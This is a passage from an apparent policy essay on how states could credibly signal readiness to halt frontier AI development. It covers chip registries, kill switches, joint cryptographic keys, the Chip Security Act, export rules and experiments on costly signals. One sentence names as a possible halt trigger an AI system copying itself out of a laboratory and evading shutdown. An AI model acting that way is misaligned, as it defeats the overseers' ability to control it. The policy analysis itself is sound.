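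- It must not see so much that it would rather break the agreement and exploit what it knows. This sets a maximum.

If the minimum openness is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot reach an agreement. If openness gave away nothing else, there would be no maximum, and they could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it did allow never reassured Washington, and that failure contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch being built, but not armies or air forces. Britain had resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses.

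AI data centres partly resemble both the warships and the Iraqi bases. They are large and fixed in place, but a single cluster may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency. Daley, who applies the theory to data centres, warns that monitors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. He adds that better analysis might make agreement harder. AI could combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images and hiring records to work out a laboratory's schedule, so a state would have to consider what its rival might infer from the same data years later. The state might then share less, and its rival, being less certain, would ask for more.

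Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley wants monitoring that lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept, but he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

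Daley has in mind an agreement that lets AI development continue under observation. A halt might be easier to monitor, because inspectors could confirm that a site's power was off without learning what its chips had been used for. But if a halt lets some chips keep running, inspectors must check what those chips are doing, which brings back the risk of spying. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), expect arms control for AI in general to fail but think that controls on superintelligence could succeed even with an imperfect balance between transparency and security.

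Exposure could even strengthen the signal, because a state can't take back what its rival has seen, which makes exposure a sunk cost. Infrastructure that costs 5 in money is far too cheap to distinguish a sincere state from a bluffing one. If opening it to the rival also exposes secrets worth 25, the total of 30 falls inside the range that does distinguish them when the chance of detection is 0.7. If the secrets are worth 50, the total is 55 and even a sincere state will refuse to open it. The rival could then easily mistake that state for a bluffing one, much as Washington misread Iraq.

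### Turning the switch back on

A state that can stop its chips in a day can also restart them just as quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their plan, which keeps the chips intact. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, they think a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips intact, it could move too quickly for others to stop it. They accept this risk because keeping the chips would let people go on using existing AI, and because they expect verification and a firm response to be enough.

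A rival may well ask why a state that was serious about halting would want to be able to reverse the halt. The best answer is that a reversible halt is easier to agree to, because each state can restart if the other cheats.

Whether either state would want to restart depends on the stakes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider two states that value winning an AI race at one and a half times the present balance of power. They calculate that if the first to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the present balance is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, and an 11 per cent risk of a catastrophe, also worth 0, cancels the advantage. But if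 winning were worth three times the present balance, the risk would have to be about 56 per cent. So the agreement is stable only between governments that don't value winning too highly, or that fear AI a great deal.

Readiness could also become a substitute for stopping. A government with a working switch can tell itself and its critics that it is safe to carry on because it can always stop later. The infrastructure would then make racing more attractive instead of tying the government's hands. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Their argument is about when to halt, but it applies especially to a government that trusts its switch. The government could reduce the danger by announcing in advance what would trigger a halt, such as a particular result in a safety test. Without such a commitment, a rival could reasonably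 interpret the switch as a plan to keep going.

### Who holds the keys

The hardest objection to answer is that a switch constrains nobody if only its builder controls it. This objection would hold for the chips that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which would need regular authorisation from the provider of the computing power.

Joint control would change that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", in which a frontier training run can begin only if several parties sign for it cryptographically. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the same rule to changes in a chip's built-in restrictions, which would require signatures from all or most member states. A state that wanted to leave would have to make new chips without the restrictions, which would give the others time to react.

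A lot depends on whether a chip needs approval from every government involved or only one. If both governments must approve, neither can restart the chips alone. Aarne and Petrie also describe the reverse, in which a licence from any one of several major states keeps a chip running. This stops rivals from shutting down a state's chips, but it also lets any of those states block a halt.

| Who must license a chip | Who can stop it | Who can restart it | Main weakness |
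|---|---|---|---|
| The builder alone | The builder | The builder | The builder can reverse a halt whenever it likes |
| Both states | Either state | Only both together | Either could shut down the other's industry |
| Either state | Only both together | Either state | Either could veto or end a halt |
| A neutral body | That body | That body | Both must trust it, and either may put pressure on it |

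Only the arrangement that requires both states' approval prevents the builder from restarting alone while still leaving it a say in the decision. It would also burden a bluffing state more than a sincere one, because a state that intends to stay halted loses little by giving up the option to restart early.

A neutral body could do the same if both states trusted it. Scher and Thiergart describe an international authority that would license chip exports to listed countries, and it might also license the chips' operation. But a great power might be able to seize the authority's keys or intimidate the people guarding them. Patell and Guest's escrow has the same weakness.

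Joint keys would also help when chips go missing. A government could hide a cluster and claim the chips were lost. If the chips needed fresh licences from both states, an honest government could prove its good faith by agreeing to let the licences for the missing chips lapse.

A joint lock might fail on one side only. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that secretly finds a way to unlock its own chips, then refuses to sign any change to the rules, so that it gets ahead while its rival stays locked. They think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to major powers. They therefore lean towards agreements that rely on verification without a joint lock, so that a state that catches its rival cheating can restart its own chips at once.

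Joint keys would be the most convincing evidence that the builder meant to stay halted, but they would also harm it the most if the rival were bluffing. Verification alone is safer and easier to accept, but it leaves each state free to restart, so the rival is reassured only as long as it keeps checking and finds no sign of a restart.

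## Other uses of the infrastructure and what they do to the signal

A rival that sees a state paying for halt infrastructure will consider its other uses. A chip registry can also help catch smugglers, and a lock that can stop a laboratory can also stop a foreign customer. The infrastructure's *private benefit* is what these uses are worth to the state even if no halt ever happens. The strength of the signal depends on the cost minus this benefit, because the benefit offsets part of what a bluffing state spends to look sincere.

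### Net cost

If *P* is the private benefit, building separates a sincere state from a bluffing one only if

*B* < *C* − *P* ≤ *S*

In the earlier example, a 70 per cent chance of catching a secret project reduced *B* to 24, while *S* was 50. Infrastructure that costs 30 is then a good signal, because a bluffing state would lose 6 by building it. Suppose, however, that the infrastructure is worth 25 to its builder even without a halt. Its net cost is then 5, so a bluffing state gains 19 by building it and will copy the sincere one.

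| Private benefit | Net cost | Sincere state's overall gain | Bluffing state's overall gain | Who builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | −6 | Only a sincere state |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | −1 | Only a sincere state |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 4 | Both |
| 25 | 5 | 45 | 19 | Both |
| 35 | −5 | 55 | 29 | Both, even if the rival ignores it |

Any benefit above 6 spoils the signal. The builder could restore the signal by spending between 49 and 75 on infrastructure still worth only 25, but a bigger system would usually have bigger private benefits.

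The effect on the signal depends on how large the rival thinks the benefit is. The builder has a motive to play the benefit down, so the rival will judge its size by what the law covers and why legislators voted for it.

The two kinds of state may also value the other uses differently, in which case building can make a rival doubt that the builder wants to stop. Suppose a system costs 30 and is worth 35 to a state that wants to win the AI race, because it holds the rival back, but only 5 to a state that sincerely prefers to stop. The racing state builds it whatever the rival thinks. The sincere state would lose 25 if the rival was not persuaded, so it builds only if it expects to be believed. A rival that knows these values has good reason not to believe it, and if the sincere state does not build as a result, only states that want to race will.

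### Export control and the Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have so far been interested in chip tracking mainly as a way to enforce export controls. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a security mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them to a "destination of concern", which covers every country under an American arms embargo, including China.

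In June, Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed adding a version of the Act to the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under his text, the requirements apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, and nothing in the Act directs the department to apply them to chips inside the United States. The Act therefore leaves out American companies' domestic data centres, as Avellar and Grunewald's export registry would.

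Under a similar clause, the Act doesn't require kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from running outside a permitted area. Neither clause is a ban. The department would later have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and could then require stronger mechanisms. The Act also leaves the department's other export powers unchanged. A Chinese lawyer could reasonably conclude that Washington had kept the option of requiring kill switches or geofencing later.

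Other parts of Huizenga's text make the purpose even clearer. The tracking methods must preserve American technological leadership. The department could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness and large numbers of untracked foreign chips were on the market. So the tracking might end once Chinese chips became good enough to compete, which is when a halt would need it most. The text also requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year on how China's missile force uses AI and exploits American and allied chips.

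The Act has become weaker since Congress first saw it. Rehman, who campaigns for a pause, compared the first two versions, and Huizenga's text loosened the second a little further:

| | May 2025 | March 2026, House committee | June 2026, Huizenga |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First mechanisms required** | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year |
| **Reports to BIS when a check fails** | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within a year | Optional |
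| **Study of stronger mechanisms** | Within a year | Within two years | Within two years |
| **Stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them** | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

The stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive as late as four years after the Act became law. The March text required the department to make chips verifiable "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas Huizenga's text requires only what is consistent with the department's own recommendations.

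One provision could directly support a halt. It allows the department to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would create a chip registry for the world outside the United States. The record is optional in both 2026 versions, but Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

The Act now looks likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senate negotiators packaged it with two other bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

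The package gained support in November after a scandal involving Nvidia and a former executive of Megaspeed whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for limits on chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, and that they might publish the text within days. As of 5 December, the Act is not yet law.

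### What Beijing could learn from the Act

Beijing could learn very little from the Act about whether Washington is ready to halt AI development. Both a government that would halt if China did and one that would never halt have reason to catch smugglers. If both were equally likely to pass the Act, Chinese analysts who saw a one-in-five chance that Washington would halt if China did should not change that estimate when the Act passes.

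The analysts might even lower their estimate of the probability that the government is sincere. Suppose they think a bluffing government would pass such a law 90 per cent of the time, to protect its lead, and a sincere one 75 per cent of the time. The odds of sincerity then fall from 1:4 to about 1:4.8, a probability of 17 per cent. The other bills in the package are also evidence of bluffing, since banning chip sales to China while American companies keep buying chips is more consistent with a plan to win than with a plan to stop.

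The private benefit is probably larger than the cost. A network of 500 landmark servers costs about as much each year as 400 AI chips, so it would pay for itself by stopping 400 chips a year from being smuggled into China, even if Washington valued keeping each chip out at only its price. MIRI estimated that smugglers had taken at least 100,000 H100s into China by late 2025. On these figures, a government with no interest in a halt should still build the network, as in the last row of the first table.

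It is also unclear whose intentions the Act would reveal. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Congress was tightening restrictions while the Trump administration had loosened some, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. Lawmakers wrote the Act, but the president would probably have to negotiate a halt, and Beijing would learn even less about his intentions from the Act.

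A government willing to halt might pass the same law for the same reasons, so none of this shows that the United States would refuse. The Act would be a more informative signal if Congress extended it to American data centres, because its value against smugglers comes mostly from chips abroad and the extension would add little to that.

### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access closed a gap in the export controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries when they could not buy them. BIS (2026) said the rule would treat rented computing power more like chips shipped abroad.

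*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the terms of the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but the rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale.

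This rule could do more for a halt than the Chip Security Act in one respect, because it gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out who is using their chips, which location checks can't show. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, says Nvidia now asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates any chips. Inspectors enforcing a halt would also want those lists.

But the rule sorts customers by nationality, whereas a halt would have to sort them by what they were doing. An American company in Malaysia can train a model of any size, while a Chinese company's supplier there may need a licence even if the company only wants to run a translation service. Beijing can see that the information is being used to help one side compete against the other.

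It is harder for Washington to separate export control from its AI safety diplomacy because of who wrote the rule. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent had agreed to the AI dialogue with China eight weeks earlier. If his department later proposed a shared chip registry, Chinese officials would remember its role in the rule.

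Chinese officials objected to the rule at once. On 17 November foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of using national security to hold back Chinese industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen, but the dispute had hardly made an American claim of restraint more believable.

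### Locks as leverage over foreign buyers

A state that could stop chips remotely could threaten any customer who depended on them. It could demand things unrelated to a halt, such as a trade concession or a vote at the United Nations. For a builder that sells chips worldwide, this leverage might be worth more than catching smugglers.

Companies have already shown that remote locks can work at a great distance. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth several million dollars from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely. The same kind of lock could also disable a machine that a customer had bought.

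On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that the company had designed to satisfy American export limits. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", hidden ways into the chip, and to supply documents. It noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and said American experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

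Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later published a longer statement saying they had no kill switches. The regulator published no evidence of either. Chinese state media kept up the criticism, and within weeks officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

Beijing was already using a tracking bill in its case against American chips, though the bill was less than three months old and no committee had passed it. But Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks before the summons, and a security warning was a convenient way to limit those sales. It is hard to tell how much of Beijing's alarm was sincere, and the same doubt would apply to any Chinese objection to a shared registry.

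Later official statements were less specific. When the Senate prepared to put the three chip bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to Chow. Liu's statement was about the whole package, and the two ministries' statements in November were about the remote-access rule. Of these four official reactions, only the regulator's was directly about tracking, while the others were mostly about losing access to chips and equipment. None of the measures they addressed would create a registry of chips inside the United States, so the reactions are poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a registry that covered the United States too.

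Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gained a second use soon after customers had begun to install it, and will not have calmed the regulator. Martin reports that when Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use the once optional tool, it also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence. Faisal writes that the software can track processors for US government audits.

### Finding targets

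A registry of data centres could also guide an attack on them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, possibly with physical attacks on its data centres. Each state holds back from seeking dominance because it expects this.

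The paper calls for chip tracking, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and hostile states. It also calls for more transparency about data centres, to prevent mistakes such as an attack on one that only serves ordinary customers. Both proposals are sensible within the standoff, but under them a state preparing for sabotage would collect much of the same information as one preparing for a halt.

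It matters whose data centres the information describes. Learning where Chinese companies rent chips may give the United States an advantage, so collecting that information is a private benefit. Giving China a list of American data centres would harm the United States, because it would help China attack them. The record in the Chip Security Act provides the first kind of information, since it would show only American officials, and not Beijing, where exported chips are.

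Even opening its own sites to inspection could serve a state's private interests. If Beijing were ready to attack any data centre that looked threatening, Washington might open some of its own just to avoid a mistaken attack, while continuing to race in others. Chinese inspectors would therefore learn most from access to the sites that Washington had the strongest reason to hide.

The United Nations inspections of Iraq give a rival good reason to fear that inspectors could serve an attacker. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went to Iraq in 1991 to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq hid a good deal from the inspectors, so in the mid-1990s they began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how it was doing so. They relied on a few governments, especially the United States, for equipment and analysis.

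In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden its own listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. UNSCOM's staff had already left Iraq for good in December 1998, on the day American and British forces began bombing the country. The targets included Saddam Hussein's security services and guards as well as suspected weapons sites.

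Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and it was partly right. But Iraq's own deception had led the inspectors to use intrusive methods, which gave American intelligence an opportunity to spy. Inspectors searching for hidden chips would face the same problem because they would need to intercept messages and follow suppliers, and a government could use either method to learn about much more than chips.

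The comparison is limited because Iraq had lost a war and could not inspect anyone in return. If American inspectors misused their access to Chinese data centres, China could retaliate against American data centres or expel the inspectors and end the halt. That threat should discourage the crudest abuses, though it would do less to stop quiet spying by both sides.

### Racing and surveillance at home

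Halt infrastructure would also help a government that wanted to build advanced AI itself. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating chips to aid inspection, but this would also let a national project train larger models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI before China did. A government with a complete registry would know which chips to take over for such a project, and it could use licence locks to deny computing power to everyone else.

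This use is the most likely to reverse the signal, because it would greatly help a state that intends to race but has almost no value to one that intends to stop. A rival would also struggle to tell the two apart from outside, since either way it would see chips moving to large, guarded sites under government control. The two cases would differ in whether the government let foreign inspectors in and whether the chips were running.

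China has similar uses for a registry. In 2025 its officials were planning a national network to pool and sell spare computing power from data centres. Such a network requires good records of what each centre has. If Beijing completed a registry for this purpose, Washington could not take it as a sign of readiness to halt.

A government could also use the infrastructure for domestic surveillance. A registry of each chip's users would show who can train large models, and locks that monitor a chip's activity could show what people use it for. Beijing already requires companies to register generative AI services for the public with the internet regulator, so this private benefit is probably higher there than in Washington. This adds to the political reasons why a registry would be a better signal from Washington than from Beijing.

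### Reducing the private benefit

The most direct remedy is for the builder to cover its own chips first. If Washington began with American data centres, it would lose most of the system's help against smuggling and all the leverage over foreign buyers. Suppose this domestic system cost 30, like the one in the example, but was worth only 5 to the government if no halt followed. The net cost would be 25, just enough to deter a bluffing state that expected to gain 24.

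That margin is thin, and a domestic registry would still have other uses. It would catch some of the smugglers who buy chips in the United States and ship them abroad, and it would also be the natural first step of a national project. Washington could address the suspicion that it is starting such a project by letting Chinese officials check the registry. Otherwise, Beijing might never know whether the registry was complete.

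Joint design would address a different fear, that the seller could hide a remote shutdown in the location checks. If American and Chinese engineers designed the checks together and published the code, each country could look for hidden functions before installing anything, which would make a shutdown harder to hide. But the engineers would also learn the system's weak points, which a bluffing state could exploit, and American export rules might restrict what they could discuss. A shared design also would not stop either government from using its own copy of the records for other purposes.

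A neutral operator could keep the records away from both governments. The United Nations tried something similar after UNSCOM, many of whose inspectors were on loan from national governments. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its own staff, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments should give intelligence to the inspectors but get none back. This addressed the worst fault of the earlier system, but the inspectors still depended on outside intelligence, and when they returned to Iraq in 2002 they could not persuade Washington that the country had disarmed. A halt would need an operator that China trusted not to spy and the United States trusted to find cheating.

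Governments could also forbid other uses by law. Congress might, for example, bar the agency that ran the registry from sharing its records with the armed forces or export-control officials. But Congress can later weaken such protections, as it did with the US census. The Census Bureau had promised to keep answers confidential, but Congress loosened the protection in 1942, during the Second World War. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress could repeal a limit on a chip registry just as easily in a crisis with China, when Beijing would most need the protection. A treaty would be harder to change, but either side could still break it secretly.

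A government could also signal readiness by publishing triggers for a halt, such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory and evading attempts to shut it down. This would tie its hands, because it would face criticism if it ignored a trigger. The infrastructure would remain just as useful against smugglers, but catching them would not offset that criticism. However, the government would probably run the investigation itself, and could decide that the event did not quite meet the definition. Both governments would therefore need access to the evidence, and the trigger would have to be clear enough for outsiders to judge.

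### Why the other uses may still be needed

Supporters of halt infrastructure can reply that nobody would build it without the private benefits. The Chip Security Act has reached the defence bill over the chip industry's objections because many lawmakers in both parties want to keep chips from China. It would probably not have advanced as a bill to prepare for a halt. If governments had to remove every other use before building, only those already convinced that a halt was needed would build.

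This reply is strong for anyone who mainly wants a fast halt. Records that officials collect to catch smugglers would still save months of searching if governments later agreed to stop, although the Act's records would leave out the chips in American data centres. Private benefits also make the infrastructure more likely to last, because they give Congress a reason to keep paying for it when no one is discussing a halt.

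A government could still send the signal later by taking a further step that has no other use. Suppose Washington had already built a tracking system to enforce export controls. It could then extend the system to American data centres and let Chinese officials verify the results. If this step meant a loss of 30 from exposed secrets and political trouble, and brought no private benefit, it would distinguish a sincere government from a bluffing one in the example, even though the original system had not.

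Beijing might not accept the offer, however. It would be dealing with officials who had spent years enforcing restrictions on Chinese companies, and with the equipment they had used to do it. It might also suspect that the real aim was to get American inspectors into Chinese data centres in return. Delay would make the offer less effective, because the longer Washington uses tracking mainly against China, the more reason Chinese companies have to buy chips that the American system doesn't cover.

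## How receivers read costly signals in experiments and past crises

Signalling theory assumes that a receiver works out which kind of state would send a costly signal and adjusts its estimate of the sender. Political scientists have tested whether people do this, mostly by showing Americans threats of war. People usually respond to signals with large costs, often ignore those with small costs, and trust each other less than the theory predicts.

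### How large a cost has to be

Quek ran the most direct test, which covered all four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. All read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then learned that the threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

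| Kind of cost | Average rating at no cost | At low cost (2) | At high cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost made the threat clearly more believable, but a low one did not. Its average rating fell slightly, as it did with low tied-hands and installment costs, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. If he was right, a cheap chip registry could look worse than having no registry, but these results are too weak to show that.

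Among low costs, only reducible ones raised the average rating. A reducible cost of 2 raised it by 0.93, slightly more than the 0.85 from a sunk cost of 10. High tied-hands costs also raised it, by 0.46. The gain from high installment costs was smaller and could be due to chance. It may have been smaller because people discount costs that a state has yet to pay.

The increases within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Ratings in the "no cost" conditions alone ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have affected people's answers.

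Halt infrastructure would probably be closer to 2 than to 10 on Quek's scale, since even the generous American programme of $630 million a year is tiny compared with the industry's spending. If Chinese officials responded as Quek's participants did, the programme's sunk costs would not make an American promise to halt more believable.

A modest reducible cost might convince a rival, but only if it worked like the one in Quek's experiment. There, the player who made a threat got all the money back after carrying it out and none otherwise. The closest equivalent in a halt is a deposit that a cheating state would forfeit. Spending on inspectors and selective locks doesn't work this way, because a state that cheats in secret benefits from it too. Quek also told participants exactly how much the player would recover, whereas a rival government would have to estimate it.

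### Senders pay, but receivers may not respond

Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) had already tested sunk costs in games played for small amounts of money. A sender threatened to fight, and a receiver chose whether to confront the sender or stay out. Half the senders were resolved and would carry out the threat, while the other half were bluffing. Any sender could attach a cost of 2 points to the threat.

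Not counting the 2-point cost, a resolved sender earned 10 points if the receiver stayed out and 4 if it didn't, while a bluffer earned 3 and 2 in the same cases. If paying persuaded the receiver to stay out, a resolved sender would finish with 8 points instead of 4, but a bluffer would finish with 1 instead of 2. Only a resolved sender had a reason to pay, so in theory a receiver who saw the sender pay should have stayed out.

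Senders partly followed this logic. In an online game with 339 American adults, 30 per cent of resolved senders paid, compared with 11 per cent of bluffers. When 64 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology played in a laboratory, the figures were 49 and 10 per cent.

Receivers responded much less. In the online game, 55 per cent stayed out after a costly threat and 51 per cent after a free one. The gap was wider in the laboratory, at 71 and 56 per cent, but it could still be due to chance.

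The online receivers overlooked useful information. Their opponents' moves came from 30 earlier senders, and 9 of the 15 resolved senders had paid, compared with 3 of the 15 bluffers. Seeing a sender pay should therefore have raised a receiver's estimate that the sender was resolved from 50 to 75 per cent. Receivers didn't know these frequencies, but they knew the payoffs and could have worked out which kind of sender had more reason to pay.

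Afterwards, the students did rate costly threats as more credible, by 3.82 to 2.71 on a scale of 0 to 6, while the online players rated the two kinds almost equally. In a third experiment, people read about a country that had mobilised its army. Telling them that the mobilisation was "very costly" rather than "not very costly" did not make them more likely to believe the country's threat.

Quek calls the difference a "sender-receiver gap". A programme to build the capacity to halt could therefore cost enough to deter every bluffing state and still fail to persuade the rival, which might hardly notice what the builder sees as an obvious sacrifice. This strengthens CSET's case for asking a rival what it would find convincing before spending the money.

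Officials might read costly signals better than experiment subjects playing for a dollar, because they have analysts and months to consider what a rival has spent. The best evidence comes from *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018), which reports a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands each made a threat more believable to both the politicians and the public.

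This result gives more support to sunk costs as signals than Quek's games did, and it suggests that surveys of ordinary people can tell us something about leaders. But the Knesset has only 120 seats, so a sample of its members is small for a survey. The politicians also differed in how much they believed the signals, and their views on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did. Even an expert in Beijing might therefore interpret an American registry according to a general view of the United States.

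### Gestures of restraint

A receiver can see whether a sender carries out a threat of war, but to believe in a halt, it has to trust the sender not to continue AI development in secret. Fewer experiments test this kind of trust than test whether receivers believe threats.

Yoder and Haynes ran a laboratory test of Kydd's model, in which a benign player can reassure a partner by taking a risk early on. They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates. Each participant learned whether they were benign or hostile, and whether the chance that their partner was benign was one in three, one in two or two in three. The participants then played two rounds. The best outcome in the second round was worth $1, and the stakes in the first ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second.

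Players in this experiment did respond to the cost of a signal. When the first round was worth least, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in it were benign. When it was worth most, almost 85 per cent were, and players who saw their partner cooperate became correspondingly more trusting. As Kydd predicted, reassurance worked best at intermediate stakes.

Even at the most favourable stakes, pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round only slightly more than 40 per cent of the time. When initial trust was low and stakes were intermediate, they failed to cooperate in that round 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Low trust was therefore a more serious obstacle for real players than for the states in Kydd's model.

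Many benign players were too cautious. When cooperating in the first round was the rational choice, they refused 43 per cent of the time. At one combination of high trust and intermediate stakes, they earned an average of $0.65 by refusing and would have earned $0.91 by cooperating. After seeing a partner cooperate, those who had refused guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players who had cooperated themselves.

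Washington and Beijing would start with low trust, so even if both sincerely wanted to halt, they could easily fail to convince each other, even with a well-chosen first step. Reassurance was also easier in the experiment than it would be in reality in one respect, because players always saw what their partner had done in the first round, while a government would have to look for hidden chips.

Surveys about real rivals also suggest that people want to see a substantial sacrifice. In the spring of 2021, researchers asked 4,575 Americans how the United States should respond if a future Russian leader closed some of Russia's military bases in the Arctic. In one version, Russia had nine bases and the United States had seven. If Russia closed one, 18 per cent of respondents wanted to close American bases in return. If it closed seven, 44 per cent did. When the United States began in the stronger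 position, a large closure raised support less, from 37 to 45 per cent.

The leader's reputation mattered too. When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base, 30 per cent of people would respond in kind if the Russian leader was known for favouring military solutions, compared with about 46 per cent if the leader was known for favouring diplomacy. Closing more bases did not reliably narrow the gap. An American president who had talked mainly about beating China might face similar suspicion in Beijing and could not count on overcoming it by spending more. A chip registry is also a weaker gesture than closing a base, because the builder keeps all its computing power.

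In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) surveyed Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They found that costly signals of Iranian goodwill were most reassuring to people who were already less suspicious of Iran. More suspicious people tended to dismiss the same evidence, so the signals pushed opinions further apart.

A registry could have the same effect on a divided Chinese government. Officials who already wanted to work with Washington might see it as proof that they were right, while those who thought the United States wanted to hold China back would look for another explanation and find one in export control. The registry would persuade Beijing only if the more trusting officials were in charge, or if it came with something the sceptics could check for themselves.

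### Alliances, bases and Cold War crises

Experiments can isolate a signal, but their participants have little at stake. Signals are harder to isolate in past crises, because governments sent several at once and the governments receiving them rarely explained which one persuaded them.

*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compares two ways for a nuclear power to protect a friendly country. It can sign a public alliance, which ties its hands because breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It can also station nuclear weapons in the country, which involves sunk and installment costs. In data from 1950 to 2000, countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to be attacked, but hosting that ally's nuclear weapons gave them no detectable extra protection. In a summary for LSE (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser concluded that words were as good as deeds and that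 the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe was particularly weak.

These deployments were expensive. Quek estimates that a NATO nuclear base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain, so two or three such bases would cost about as much as the $630 million halt programme.

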